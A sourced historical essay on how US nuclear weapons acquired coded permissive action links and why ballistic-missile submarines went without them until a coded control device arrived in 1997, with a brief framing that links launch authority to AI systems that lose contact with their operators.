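# US missile submarines without permissive action links, and the comparison with AI autonomy

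## How American nuclear weapons got coded locks, and why submarine missiles did not

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon system. It blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The people who look after the weapon normally do not have the code, and higher authority sends it to them if it decides to use the weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first on weapons it kept in Europe, and over the next quarter century most of the arsenal got a PAL or something similar.

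American nuclear-powered submarines carrying nuclear-armed ballistic missiles (SSBNs) first went to sea in 1960, with no lock that needed a code from outside the boat. The Navy finished installing one only in 1997. Before that, a crew had no right to launch (launch authority) without an order from the president or a successor, but it had on board everything it physically needed to do so (launch capability). This history is mostly about the gap between the two, which is also why it bears on AI systems that may lose contact with their operators.

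Missile submarines are meant to survive a first strike. An enemy knows where the bomber airfields and missile silos are, but a submarine at sea is very hard to find. An enemy who destroyed everything on land would still have to expect retaliation, which is supposed to deter him from attacking. The Navy got its first such boat, USS *George Washington*, by enlarging an attack submarine by almost half to make room for Polaris missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's history. By January 1988, missile submarines carried about half of all American strategic warheads, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article (1988), which also describes the president's links to them as "few, fragile, and one-way". Staying hidden makes communication difficult. A submerged submarine listens on very low radio frequencies that carry only a few bits a second, and it avoids transmitting.

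Commanders want a nuclear weapon to always work when they properly order its use and never work otherwise. This is the always/never requirement, and a measure that helps with one half can easily damage the other. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper at MIT (Elliott, 2005), gives an example from the submarine force. The W47, the warhead of the early Polaris missiles, had a wire of cadmium and boron running into its fissile core. The wire absorbed neutrons, so an accidental explosion should produce little or no nuclear yield. A mechanism pulled the wire out to arm the warhead, but the wire grew brittle with age and tended to snap as it was pulled, which left the warhead safe but unusable. Much of the submarine fleet carried warheads with this defect until engineers gave up on the wire and modified them.

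A coded lock can also prevent authorized use of a weapon even when nothing is broken. Elliott points out that if one headquarters holds all the codes, losing that headquarters or its communications could disable the whole stockpile. If the codes are held further down the chain of command, more people can leak or misuse them.

### The locks begin in Europe

The first PALs came more from worry about allies than from worry about American officers. In the late 1950s the United States stationed warheads in Europe for allied aircraft and missiles to deliver, on the understanding that Americans would keep custody of them. According to a press report of November 1965, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, officials had given Congress the impression that Americans would keep the warheads locked up separately until an attack came. Within months, Congress's atomic energy committee found that the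 Defense Department had already mounted some of them on allied weapons.

A subcommittee toured the bases in the winter of 1960. In the best-known story from that trip, the visitors found a fully armed German or Turkish aircraft on the runway with a pilot from that country in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

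Sandia, the federal laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, then built prototypes of an electromechanical lock. It was first called the Prescribed Action Link. "Permissive" replaced "prescribed" because it sounded less restrictive, and the military needed some persuading. On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked for "urgent attention" to stronger control over nuclear weapons in NATO, according to the National Security Archive's commentary, which OpEdNews reposted as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020).

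The decision came on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Kennedy committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", in American as well as allied hands. Attached was a paper of 29 May by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which is the more interesting document because it sets out what a lock might be for. Wiesner listed four possible objectives, in order of technical difficulty:

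1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces under high tension or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing safeguards had already met the first, at least in part. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with the lock, and nobody had yet built any.

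Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock with a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to detonate. Crews would keep the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in self-destructing safes. Wiesner offered five versions of the programme. The cheapest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for $2.9 million by June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, listed in the White House cost table at about $23 million, with installation complete in August 1964.

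This widest option even took in the bombs of attack aircraft on American carriers in European waters. Polaris appears in none of the five.

### What the services feared

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough given what they had to do. They feared that a lock might jam, or that a commander under attack might have working weapons but not the code to unlock them. The services also disliked losing independence, because the locks would give whoever held the codes a new veto over the officers who held the weapons.

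Wiesner argued that the device was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. He acknowledged that a weapon would not work if the number never came from higher headquarters, but he called this a problem of communication and management. The number could travel wherever a "go code" could, he observed, and any control at all presumably required a go code. If the situation became bad enough, headquarters could release the numbers to the American custodians in the field, and the locks would no longer restrict the weapons' use. The military came to accept PALs partly because the locks let them scatter weapons widely in a crisis, out of reach of a single Soviet strike, and still keep control of them.

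Even so, the locks spread slowly. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme top priority that March. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August the department put off any decision on locks for Minuteman, the new land-based missile, until it had a feasibility report. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and installing the rest took two more years. As late as 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks.

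The locks improved over time. The early electromechanical ones took a four-digit code and allowed any number of guesses, so they would slow down a rogue officer but would not stop a thief who had enough time. Later types limited the number of guesses, and by the 1980s some could disable the weapon.

In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) describes a mixed arrangement for bombers. PALs protected the bombs in storage on base. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they zeroed out the PALs, leaving the bombs unlocked, and relied instead on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. The Navy eventually did something similar, putting a lock on the submarine's launch system but none in the warhead.

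### The Minuteman zeros

Installing a lock doesn't guarantee that it will prevent an unauthorized launch, and the Minuteman missile is the famous example. Two-person crews in underground control centers would have launched these missiles, under the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC). Bruce Blair, who was one of the launch officers in the early 1970s and later became a researcher and arms-control campaigner, claimed in a 2004 essay that SAC had installed the locks civilian leaders wanted and then quietly set them all to 00000000, because it worried more about delay in a war than about an unauthorized launch. He said this lasted until 1977.

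The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked whether this was true. The military answered that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov reported in *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with documents. In the Minuteman technical manual in force in June 1973, the eight code switches on the launch panel are set to 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist includes a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual includes a step for inserting an unlock code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change was made because SAC wanted to let one crew member sleep on shift. This meant relaxing the rule that two people watch each other at all times, so SAC needed a technical safeguard to compensate. It removed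 the enable code from the control centers and installed panels that would work only with a code from the emergency action message, the coded and authenticated message that carries a launch order. The stated purpose was to eliminate the control center's "independent launch capability".

The Air Force's sentence may be true in a narrow sense. The manual describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been a dial position that let a stored code through, and not the code itself. Or "used" may refer only to wartime launches, of which there have been none. Either reading is compatible with the main point, that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles with what it already had in the capsule. SAC's history implies that crews had this capability, because it says SAC eliminated it.

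SAC's motive is less certain. The manuals show how the switches were set but not why, and the explanation comes mainly from Blair. Elliott gives the same account but takes it from Blair's essay, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Why the submarines went without

For most of the period before 1977, submarines were less of an exception than they look, because Minuteman crews could also launch without a code from outside. After 1977, submarine crews were the only ones in the strategic forces who could, and people began to ask why. Four explanations are in circulation, and they are not equally well documented.

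Of the explanations for leaving submarine missiles without locks, foreign custody is the most likely to date from the time of the decision. No ally ever had custody of a Polaris missile at sea, and Memorandum 160 concerned weapons sent to NATO commands. Foreign custody explains why weapons in Europe got locks first, but it explains less well why submarine missiles went without them for the next thirty-five years. Wiesner's list included unauthorized use by American forces, and the order covered bombs on American carriers, which were not in foreign hands either. He also recommended building a lock into the electronics of all future weapons, so that the option would always exist. Neither he nor Kennedy gave a reason for leaving out Polaris, and later writers inferred the link between custody and the submarine exception.

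People at the time documented the weakness of communications with missile submarines, but neither passage cited here gives it as a reason to leave off locks. Warrior Maven's *A Soviet Nuke Attack Could Have Cut Off U.S. Missile Submarines* quotes government scientific advisers who thought the "go" message could ultimately reach Polaris boats under attack, but who called it imperative to build a network with alternate paths. The General Accounting Office reported in *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems* (1979) that the Navy considered its radio relay aircraft its only survivable link to the submarines.

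The communications argument is also weaker than it sounds, because Wiesner's point about the go code applies at sea too. A launch message that gets through can carry the unlock code, and without a message the crew has no authority to launch anyway. A lock makes a difference mainly when a message arrives too garbled to yield the code, or when an enemy might be tempted to cut the radio links because he thinks that would disarm the fleet. Those are real concerns, but the Navy was in a poor position to raise them. John Weinstein, writing in the Naval Submarine League's journal in about 1988 while working for the Navy Department, dismissed the description "few, fragile and one-way" as a myth and said contact with alert submarines had been "virtually unbroken" over the previous two decades.

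The Navy's defence was the size of the crew. Firing a submarine's missiles takes the cooperation of many people, whereas a Minuteman capsule holds two. Admiral Holland, a former director of theater and strategic nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, gave this as the service's position in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, a letter of about 1999. He wrote that advocates of land-based missiles started the argument over Navy launches, and only in the late 1970s. That would explain why so few documents from the 1960s make this defence, since hardly anyone was asking for one then. Holland's memory may not be reliable, though. He also wrote that the Air Force put PALs on Minuteman because a two-man crew needed an outside input to launch, but according to SAC's own evidence, no such input existed until 1977.

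The last reason is service independence, and the most candid source on it is Jerry Miller, a defender of the Navy. He had helped defend Polaris in a 1961 war game at SAC headquarters, when the missile threatened the budgets of the bomber and land-missile forces. In a letter to the Naval Submarine League's journal in about 1987, he complained that critics of Trident, the successor to Polaris, gave no credence to the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers. He thought that if PALs made Trident much less reliable, planners would depend on it less, which would be bad for peace "or the Navy's role in the events of the future". The letter is good evidence of how some naval officers saw the matter in the 1980s, but not of what anyone decided in 1960. Miller was responding to a campaign already under way, which included a Harvard conference in February 1986, and he wanted some bright young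 lieutenants to prepare for the fight.

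## Launch control on missile submarines without a lock, and the dispute up to 1991

Two unclassified Navy memos describe how a crew would have launched its missiles before there was a coded lock. John Weinstein reproduced both in an article for the Naval Submarine League in about 1988. The first, from the Chief of Naval Operations (the head of the service) on 27 September 1984, is mostly about who may order a launch. The second, dated 11 July 1986, lists the safeguards on board. The memos leave out a good deal, but they give enough detail to follow a launch from beginning to end.

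A launch would begin with an emergency action message arriving by radio. A two-man team would check that the message was authentic. At the same time, the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, would each check it independently.

Next, a two-man control team would determine which missiles the message released for launch, and the captain and executive officer would verify the result themselves. The captain and the weapons officer would then check the targets assigned in the fire control system, which prepares the missiles for launch.

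The crew would also need keys held by different people. Only a two-man control team could get the keys to the fire control system, only the captain could get the keys to the launchers, and only the weapons officer controlled the "tactical firing key". The captain and the executive officer also each had to give the crew a launch authorization in a set format, and the captain could stop the process at any point.

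Taken literally, this required at least five people: the captain, the executive officer, the weapons officer and a team of two. It required more if one pair authenticated the message and another held the fire control keys. The sailors who ran the boat and the missile equipment would also have had to cooperate. The Navy screened everyone before they entered its nuclear weapons programme and monitored them afterwards.

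### Permitted to launch and able to launch

In the carefully worded 1984 memo, the Chief of Naval Operations wrote that a submarine commander is under no circumstances "empowered" to arm and fire nuclear weapons without specific authorization from the president or a successor. This statement concerns launch authority, and nobody in the dispute seems to have doubted it.

Weinstein went further when he introduced the 1986 memo, writing that the safeguards prevent even a "group of individuals" from releasing a weapon. This can't be true of every group. In 1985 Commodore Theodore Lewin, who directed the Navy staff's strategic submarine division, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a launch without a presidential command was "procedurally" impossible. When asked, he confirmed that nothing in the machinery required a presidential unlock.

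The exchange appears in an article by R. B. Kelley, an analyst at a defense contractor, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in January 1988. Citing books by Bruce Blair and Paul Bracken, Kelley concluded that crews could already physically arm and launch their missiles without an order. He added that a mad captain could not do this alone and that no policy allowed a crew to do it together. Earlier in the article, however, he had written that nobody could arm or launch the missiles without a perfectly received message. The two statements are compatible only if the earlier one describes the rules rather than the equipment.

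The safeguards in the 1986 memo divide the same way. A key physically stops anyone who doesn't have it, while authentication only lets the crew check whether they ought to go on. Every key needed for a launch was already on the boat, so the keys would not have stopped the crew if everyone needed for a launch had agreed to ignore the result, or to launch with no message at all.

### The Navy's case

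The Navy's main argument was that a launch required many people. Admiral Holland added, in a letter to the Naval Submarine League from about 1999, that the critics simply preferred mechanical interlocks to human ones. He complained that more devices would reduce the emphasis on crew selection and training.

The argument from numbers has considerable merit. Someone plotting a launch on a submarine would have had to recruit the other keyholders one at a time without any of them reporting him, and most of them could have stopped the plan by withholding a key. This would have been much harder than a conspiracy between two officers in a missile capsule.

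The submarine's invulnerability also helps the Navy's case, perhaps more than its advocates noticed. In a companion piece to Kelley's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Holland argued that forces that an enemy cannot destroy "need not be committed hurriedly". He was writing about how fast orders have to travel, but his argument also applies to unauthorized launch. Crews of bombers and land-based missiles have a reason to act on doubtful information, because their weapons may be destroyed if they wait, while a submarine crew can listen for another day without that risk.

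Theft was one of the main reasons for putting locks on weapons elsewhere. In a statement to the Senate, the political scientist Feaver (2017) explained that PALs went on weapons in remote places near potential battlefields, and left them inert in the hands of a thief. Theft was hardly an issue at sea, since it is hard to see how anyone would steal a ballistic missile from a submerged submarine.

The Navy already ran the whole force on trust. Holland imagined a general asking how anyone ashore could know that a submarine was where it should be. The man in charge replied that he had ordered the submarine there and the captain hadn't reported being anywhere else. Vice Admiral Jerry Miller particularly liked this passage. He wrote to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1988) column that June that academics who had never been in a tight military situation tended not to understand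 it.

No American submarine ever launched a missile without an order. This is weaker evidence for the Navy's position than it seems, because the critics also thought such a launch was very unlikely in any given year, but worried about how bad the consequences would be.

### The critics' case

Miller had summarized the critics' fears in about 1987, in the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions*. He wrote that they imagined a captain who "blows up the world of his own volition" or gets his crew to help him do it. The launch procedure largely prevents a captain from acting alone, but it is a weaker safeguard if his crew helps him.

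The captain has a part in almost every step of the 1986 procedure. He authenticates the message, verifies the missiles and the targets, holds the launcher keys and gives one of the two launch authorizations. The people who check him are his subordinates, and on patrol they have spent weeks trusting what he tells them. Five people make five independent checks only if each would refuse him. However, the executive officer and the two-man team look at the message themselves. A captain with no valid message would have to persuade them to ignore what they could see, which would be hard in peacetime even if he were charismatic.

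A large crew does not protect against an honest mistake, because everyone who would refuse to join an illegal launch would help with one that looked legal. The defence is independent authentication, which probably works well against a misread message. But Weinstein mentions that boats on patrol took part in many command exercises, partly to test how crews validated messages. If a crew had somehow mistaken an exercise for a real order, a coded lock would still have prevented a launch, because the exercise message would not have contained a working code.

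Kelley also worried that espionage would let the Soviets read messages sent to submarines. These broadcasts are easy to intercept, and the Walker spy ring had specialized in compromising Navy communications, including the ciphers. Forging a launch order would be much harder than reading messages, and a lock would help against forgery only if the spies had not also obtained the unlock code.

The most worrying case is a crew cut off in a war. Kelley and Holland disagreed about nearly everything else, but both expected a crew to notice if its communication links began failing. The Navy was then introducing an extremely low frequency (ELF) transmitter whose signal could reach submarines at depth. If the signal stopped, a crew would know that something might be wrong and would come up to listen on other channels. Kelley added that the loss of the signal could indicate that an attack on the United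 States had begun.

Suppose the crew comes up and hears nothing for days. Under the rules, as Kelley put it, the submarine "must sit out the war". But the men would have good reason to think that their country was destroyed and their families dead. A Trident submarine of the time could carry 192 warheads, and the crew would have all the keys. The Navy's argument about numbers depends on plotters having to hide from everyone else on board, but in this case the men could discuss a launch openly.

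Nobody knows what a crew would do in that position, and peacetime screening and training can't reproduce it. Before the coded control device, the only thing preventing a launch would have been the crew's willingness to keep obeying a government that might no longer exist.

Some of the argument was less substantive. Miller published an article called "Who Needs PALs?" in the Naval Institute's magazine in July 1988, and Feaver replied with a co-author in October. In a footnote, Miller also repeated a claim that an FBI report linked the Center for Defense Information, a group critical of Pentagon policy, to KGB disinformation. The Center's deputy director, a retired rear admiral, answered in the November letters section, also titled *Comment and Discussion* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1988). He wrote that the report mentioned his organization twice but made no such link. About a decade later, Holland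 was still writing that the real aim of those who wanted more locks was nuclear disarmament.

### Did poor communications justify leaving out the lock?

Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense when the first PALs were installed, gave the best-known explanation for the exception. He said that submarine missiles had no lock because communication of the authorizing code "might conceivably be broken off", in remarks printed in the *Washington Post* in July 1985 and quoted by Kelley. A submarine deep underwater was hard to contact. McNamara's account carries some weight because he was in office at the time, though he gave it more than twenty years later.

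Kelley examined the weaknesses of each communication link to the submarines. Very low frequency (VLF) radio, the main channel, penetrates no more than about 30 feet of seawater, so a submarine has to slow down and trail a long antenna near the surface. Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio goes much deeper, but it takes about 15 minutes to send a three-letter signal, and a single nuclear strike could knock out the whole system. TACAMO, the Navy's radio relay aircraft, would need fuel, spare parts and usable runways during a nuclear war. Because submarines don't reply, the president could not know whether an order had arrived.

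Holland answered that an enemy would need many high-altitude nuclear explosions, spread over the globe, to silence all the shore stations. TACAMO aircraft had been in the air continuously since 1973, flying random patterns over the ocean. Every Navy ship also carried a powerful radio, and the Navy could link the ships into a network if all other communications were lost. He claimed that a launch order would reach the submarines before it reached the land-based missile crews.

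Weinstein's claim of "virtually unbroken" contact appears to have had the best evidence behind it. He wrote for the Naval Submarine League that an agency outside the Navy evaluated communications on every missile submarine patrol, and he used its analyses as his source. In June 1988 Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars told a League symposium that he was very pleased to see the question of fragility "being put to rest".

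The dispute wasn't quite settled. Weinstein's record came from twenty years of peace, while Kelley was writing about war. Even the Navy had counted only TACAMO as survivable in 1979, according to *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems*. Holland's network of ships may have helped by 1988, but he gave no figures for it. Kelley was probably closer to the truth about wartime, and Weinstein was right about ordinary patrols. Even Miller, who did not favor locks, told the U.S. Naval Institute that Kelley had a point. He thought the links were good enough for retaliation but could not support a long, controlled nuclear war.

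Who was right matters surprisingly little for the lock. Wiesner's point about the go code implies that the unlock code could have been sent in the same message as the launch order, and without an order an obedient crew would not have launched anyway. McNamara's explanation therefore works only if a message could arrive with the order readable but the code damaged. But Kelley points out that a crew could not act on a launch message unless it arrived perfectly. Adding a code would have made the message slightly longer, a real but small drawback on a slow channel.

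The explanation may have been stronger in the 1960s. Holland recalled that submarines travelling to and from their patrol areas used to stop and listen only every eight hours or so. Even then, a missed broadcast would have delayed the launch order as much as the code.

The fear that a lock would tempt an enemy to cut the communications links is coherent, although no official cited here raised it. If a crew can physically launch without a message, an enemy can't be certain that destroying the transmitters will prevent a launch, and that uncertainty might deter him from trying. This works only if the enemy thinks the crew might disobey, and the US government repeatedly said in public that it wouldn't, as in the 1984 memo. In the same year Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that Soviet missiles could be effective against the communications facilities, without which,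 he said, "the submarines are rendered ineffective". His testimony seems inconsistent with a policy of omitting the lock to keep the Soviets guessing.

### Had anyone given permission in advance?

All of this assumes that a captain who heard nothing had no authority to launch. Predelegation, meaning permission given in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, could have given him that authority. The United States did predelegate, but for many years there was almost no documentary proof of it. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made public papers, many heavily censored, on President Eisenhower's decisions. He signed an authorization in May 1957 and approved instructions to commanders in late 1959.

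The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained the arrangement to the head of the Strategic Air Command in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The president had authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by him or by someone acting for him. The Chiefs described this as an emergency measure in case an attack disrupted communications. A submarine cut off from command would face the same problem, which raises the question of whether the authorization extended to submarine captains.

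The known documents suggest that this authority didn't extend to submarine captains. The top commanders who could respond if the president was out of reach included those of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, according to the National Security Archive. James Lay, who ran the staff of the National Security Council, wrote in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that one draft contemplated also including commanders of joint task forces and of other commands "equivalent in stature to the numbered forces". The commander of a numbered fleet or air force is several ranks above a submarine captain. Eisenhower was uneasy about going even that far. Papers released later by the National Security Archive record his concern that nobody should pass the authority down to a lower-level commander, such as the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific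 approval.

Predelegation did affect other weapons. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) concerns the thousands of nuclear air defense weapons that the United States planned to use against Soviet bombers. A bomber attack would have left very little time to consult anyone. By contrast, missile submarines were the one force that could wait.

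Coded locks also work against predelegation, because a commander with advance permission to use a weapon still can't use it without the code. In *The President and the Bomb*, the historian Wellerstein (2016) presents the Kennedy administration's locks as part of an effort to return the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president after Eisenhower had shared it with others. Submarine crews could launch without a code but, as far as anyone has shown, never had advance permission to do so.

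The Atlantic commander is the closest link to the submarines in the known documents. If he had authority to act without the president, he could presumably have ordered a launch by missile submarines under his command. But he would still have had to send them a message, and a captain who heard from neither him nor the White House would have had no launch order. Such an order would also seem to conflict with the 1984 memo, which allows only the president or a successor to authorize a launch. Perhaps any such authority had lapsed by then, or perhaps the Navy left it out because the memo was unclassified.

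The instructions to the Atlantic commander don't settle the matter. Eisenhower approved them before the first Polaris submarine went to sea, and the published text, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, still has gaps. Censors have removed the end of a sentence that sets out what the commander may do once a nuclear attack on the United States has been confirmed.

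## The coded control device, from the 1992 recommendation to 1997 and after

Critics of the Navy's arrangement got the change they wanted soon after the Cold War ended. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the George H. W. Bush administration to order an independent review of nuclear weapons safeguards. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a federal advisory committee on nuclear fail-safe and risk reduction, and chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair it. "Fail-safe" here means safeguards against the unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon.

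### The Kirkpatrick committee

The committee finished its report in 1992. Most of its findings and recommendations are still classified, and the government has released only a redacted version. The fullest public guide is the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI campaigns for reviews of this kind and has Nunn as a co-chair, so it is not neutral about what the committee achieved. But the summary's account of the submarine lock relies partly on official documents that anyone can check.

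Cheney's committee had to assess whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out an authorized order reliably and on time. Officials called this "assure/assure-against", which is the same as the always/never requirement. The committee also had to judge whether it was desirable and feasible to have a coded control device for nuclear weapons at sea, and a device that could destroy any American nuclear weapon after a mistaken launch.

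Five study groups did much of the detailed work, including one on "positive control devices" and one on remote destruction. The committee heard from experts outside government, had people attack its reasoning, and took account of dissenting views. It recommended a device that would make a submarine crew depend on a message from outside to use its missiles. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, counts more than 50 steps that came out of the committee's work. He handled defense policy on the National Security Council staff from 1993 to 2001, while the government was carrying out many of those steps.

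The committee's reasons for wanting the lock are not public, but they may reflect its view that the threat of a massive surprise attack on the United States had virtually disappeared. It worried more about nuclear weapons spreading to other countries. A lock is most dangerous to its owner in a surprise attack, so it would carry less risk if such an attack had become very unlikely. A crew was also less likely to be cut off in a nuclear war, for the same reason. But the Navy had always argued from the needs of deterrence, and those had become much less pressing.

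The destruct device seems never to have been adopted. The study group proposed five options, and NTI found little public information about what happened to them. Gower (2019), a retired British rear admiral, wrote in *United Kingdom* that nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile after launch. Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool in Georgia that it shares with the United States, so the American ones presumably have no destruct device either.

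### From the 1994 review to 1997

The Clinton administration took up the recommendation in its Nuclear Posture Review, the first review of American nuclear policy in 15 years, which it chartered in October 1993. The civilian office of the Secretary of Defense and the military's Joint Staff jointly led the review, and the armed services had representatives in the working groups, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995). The Navy therefore had a chance to object, though whether it did is unknown. President Clinton approved the results on 18 September 1994.

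Defense Secretary William Perry announced them four days later, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994). The United States would put coded control devices on all its nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", by 1997. It would also upgrade the coded locks on Minuteman III missiles and B-52 bombers. The planned Trident fleet would shrink from 18 submarines to 14, so fewer submarines would need the devices.

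Work on the submarines had evidently started by then. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Defense (1995) listed "completing the Trident Coded Control Device," planned for 1997, among the few Kirkpatrick committee recommendations that still needed attention. The department considered the vast majority of the others finished or well underway.

Accounts differ slightly on when the Navy finished. NTI, relying on secondary sources, gives 1996 or 1997. The more exact date is 1 October 1997, by which time the new system was fully in effect. This date fits the plans of 1994 and 1995 and is the first day of a federal budget year, a natural deadline for such a programme. The Navy probably fitted the boats one after another, so some may well have had the device in 1996, but 1997 is the right year for the fleet as a whole.

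### What the device does

The Navy has not published the design, but a crew no longer has on board everything it needs to launch. Higher authority sends the missing item with the launch order. The item could be a number that someone enters into the launch system, or the combination to a safe with a key inside. Without an order, the crew cannot readily supply the item itself, however many of its members agree to launch, so the equipment now enforces the requirement for an order, which used to be only a rule.

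A lock inside a warhead still protects the weapon after a theft. The submarine device controls the launch system, so it would not stop thieves from using a warhead they had taken off its missile in port. Britain uses missiles from the shared pool and, as Gower wrote, has no device like the American one, so the American device is presumably in equipment that belongs to the submarine, though this evidence is indirect.

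Another reason for putting the device in the launch system, besides the low risk of theft at sea, was probably that nobody had to alter the warhead. The committee had also wanted new weapons to have protection equivalent to a Category F PAL, an advanced type of warhead lock. By 1995 the Department of Defense was looking for alternatives, because a moratorium on nuclear tests might rule this out.

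Some sources still call the submarine device a permissive action link. The 1995 annual report encouraged this by promising "system-level CCDs or permissive action links (PALs)" on all American nuclear weapons, as if the two were interchangeable. The UK Defence Journal also uses the term for the control on American Tridents. The term is correct in its broad sense, but it misleads readers who take it to mean a lock in the warhead.

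The same article overstates what the technology does when it claims that only the president, or someone with delegated control, can authorize a launch. The lock opens for the right code no matter who sent it. The device took a capability away from submarine crews and gave part of it to the people ashore who hold the codes. They can't fire a missile without a crew, but a crew would probably obey a properly formatted order that contained a working code. The number of people with access to the codes, and the safeguards against their misusing it, therefore matter much more than they did before 1997.

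A lock also cannot take back an order. Andreasen mentions the film *Crimson Tide* (1995), in which an American missile submarine receives a valid launch order, then a second message that breaks off before anyone can read it. The captain and executive officer fight over whether to launch. According to the film's epilogue, Washington was taking steps to prevent such a thing. But if the code had come with the first order, the captain would have had it. The device would have stopped him only if there had been no valid order.

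The British handle this danger through the timing of the firing message. Gower wrote that every briefing officer would advise a prime minister with any doubts to hold the message back until the last safe moment. A later message cancelling the strike might not arrive in time.

### What a lock costs in reliability

The Navy had feared that a lock would prevent some properly ordered launches. The number depends mostly on how the code reaches the submarine, as the following example shows. Its figures are only illustrative because the real ones are secret.

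Suppose that a wartime launch order has a 95% chance of reaching a submarine in readable form. Without a lock, the crew can carry out the order 95% of the time. With a lock, the crew also needs a code, which headquarters sends in a separate message that has the same 95% chance of arriving. If the two messages succeed or fail independently, the crew gets both about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). An admiral could reasonably object that the lock nearly doubles the failure rate, from 5% to about 10%.

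If headquarters puts the code inside the order, the crew receives both or neither, so the share of orders it can carry out stays at 95%, minus any failures of the device itself. A device that jams once in a thousand times would reduce that to about 94.9%. The code also makes the message slightly longer, which gives interference more chances to garble it. If the code adds a tenth to the length and errors occur at a steady rate, the chance of a clean message falls from 95% to 0.95^1.1, or 94.5%. With both effects, the crew can carry out about 94.4% of orders. This loss is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the transmitters would survive.

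Even the 90% is probably too pessimistic for a separate code. In a war, messages to submarines would fail largely because the enemy had destroyed transmitters, so the order and the code would tend to fail together. A separate code reduces reliability most when messages fail at random.

In all these designs, the lock also prevents the crew from firing when no message comes. In the example, any one submarine receives no message 5% of the time. If ten submarines are at sea and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one receives no message is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Without a lock, that submarine's crew would have working missiles, no orders and every reason to fear the worst. Giving up about half a percentage point of reliability to prevent an unauthorized launch by that crew seems worthwhile, at least for a country that doesn't want the crew to act without orders.

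Headquarters could presumably weaken the protection by releasing the codes before deciding to launch, much as Wiesner had suggested for weapons in Europe. Whether American plans provide for this is not public.

The public record does not show how the device has performed, or whether any crew attempted an unauthorized launch before or after 1997. The device may have delayed launches in exercises, or it may never have caused any trouble. Without this information, nobody outside the government can compare the two periods to judge how much difference the device made.

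### Why Britain chose differently

Britain has sent Trident missiles to sea without a lock since 1994. It has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one on patrol. The government was slow to discuss this lack of a lock. In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked whether the British Tridents would have coded control devices or PALs, as all American systems were supposed to. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on command arrangements, but that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent".

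According to the UK Defence Journal, the British government revealed in 2007 that its nuclear weapons had no PALs. Until 1998 the air force also had nuclear bombs, which it armed by turning a key in a simple lock like a bicycle lock. Gower is the better source on the submarines, because he was the senior policy officer for nuclear command and control at the Ministry of Defence. He used only public information, but stated plainly that the system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic". He added that one can deduce that every boat sails with all the information it needs to launch.

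He gave Britain's policy of "last resort" as the reason. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. Only the prime minister knows what the letters say. A commander who suspected such an attack would have to complete a long and complicated series of checks before opening the letter. These arrangements are as old as the British missile submarine force, but the government made them public only in 2008.

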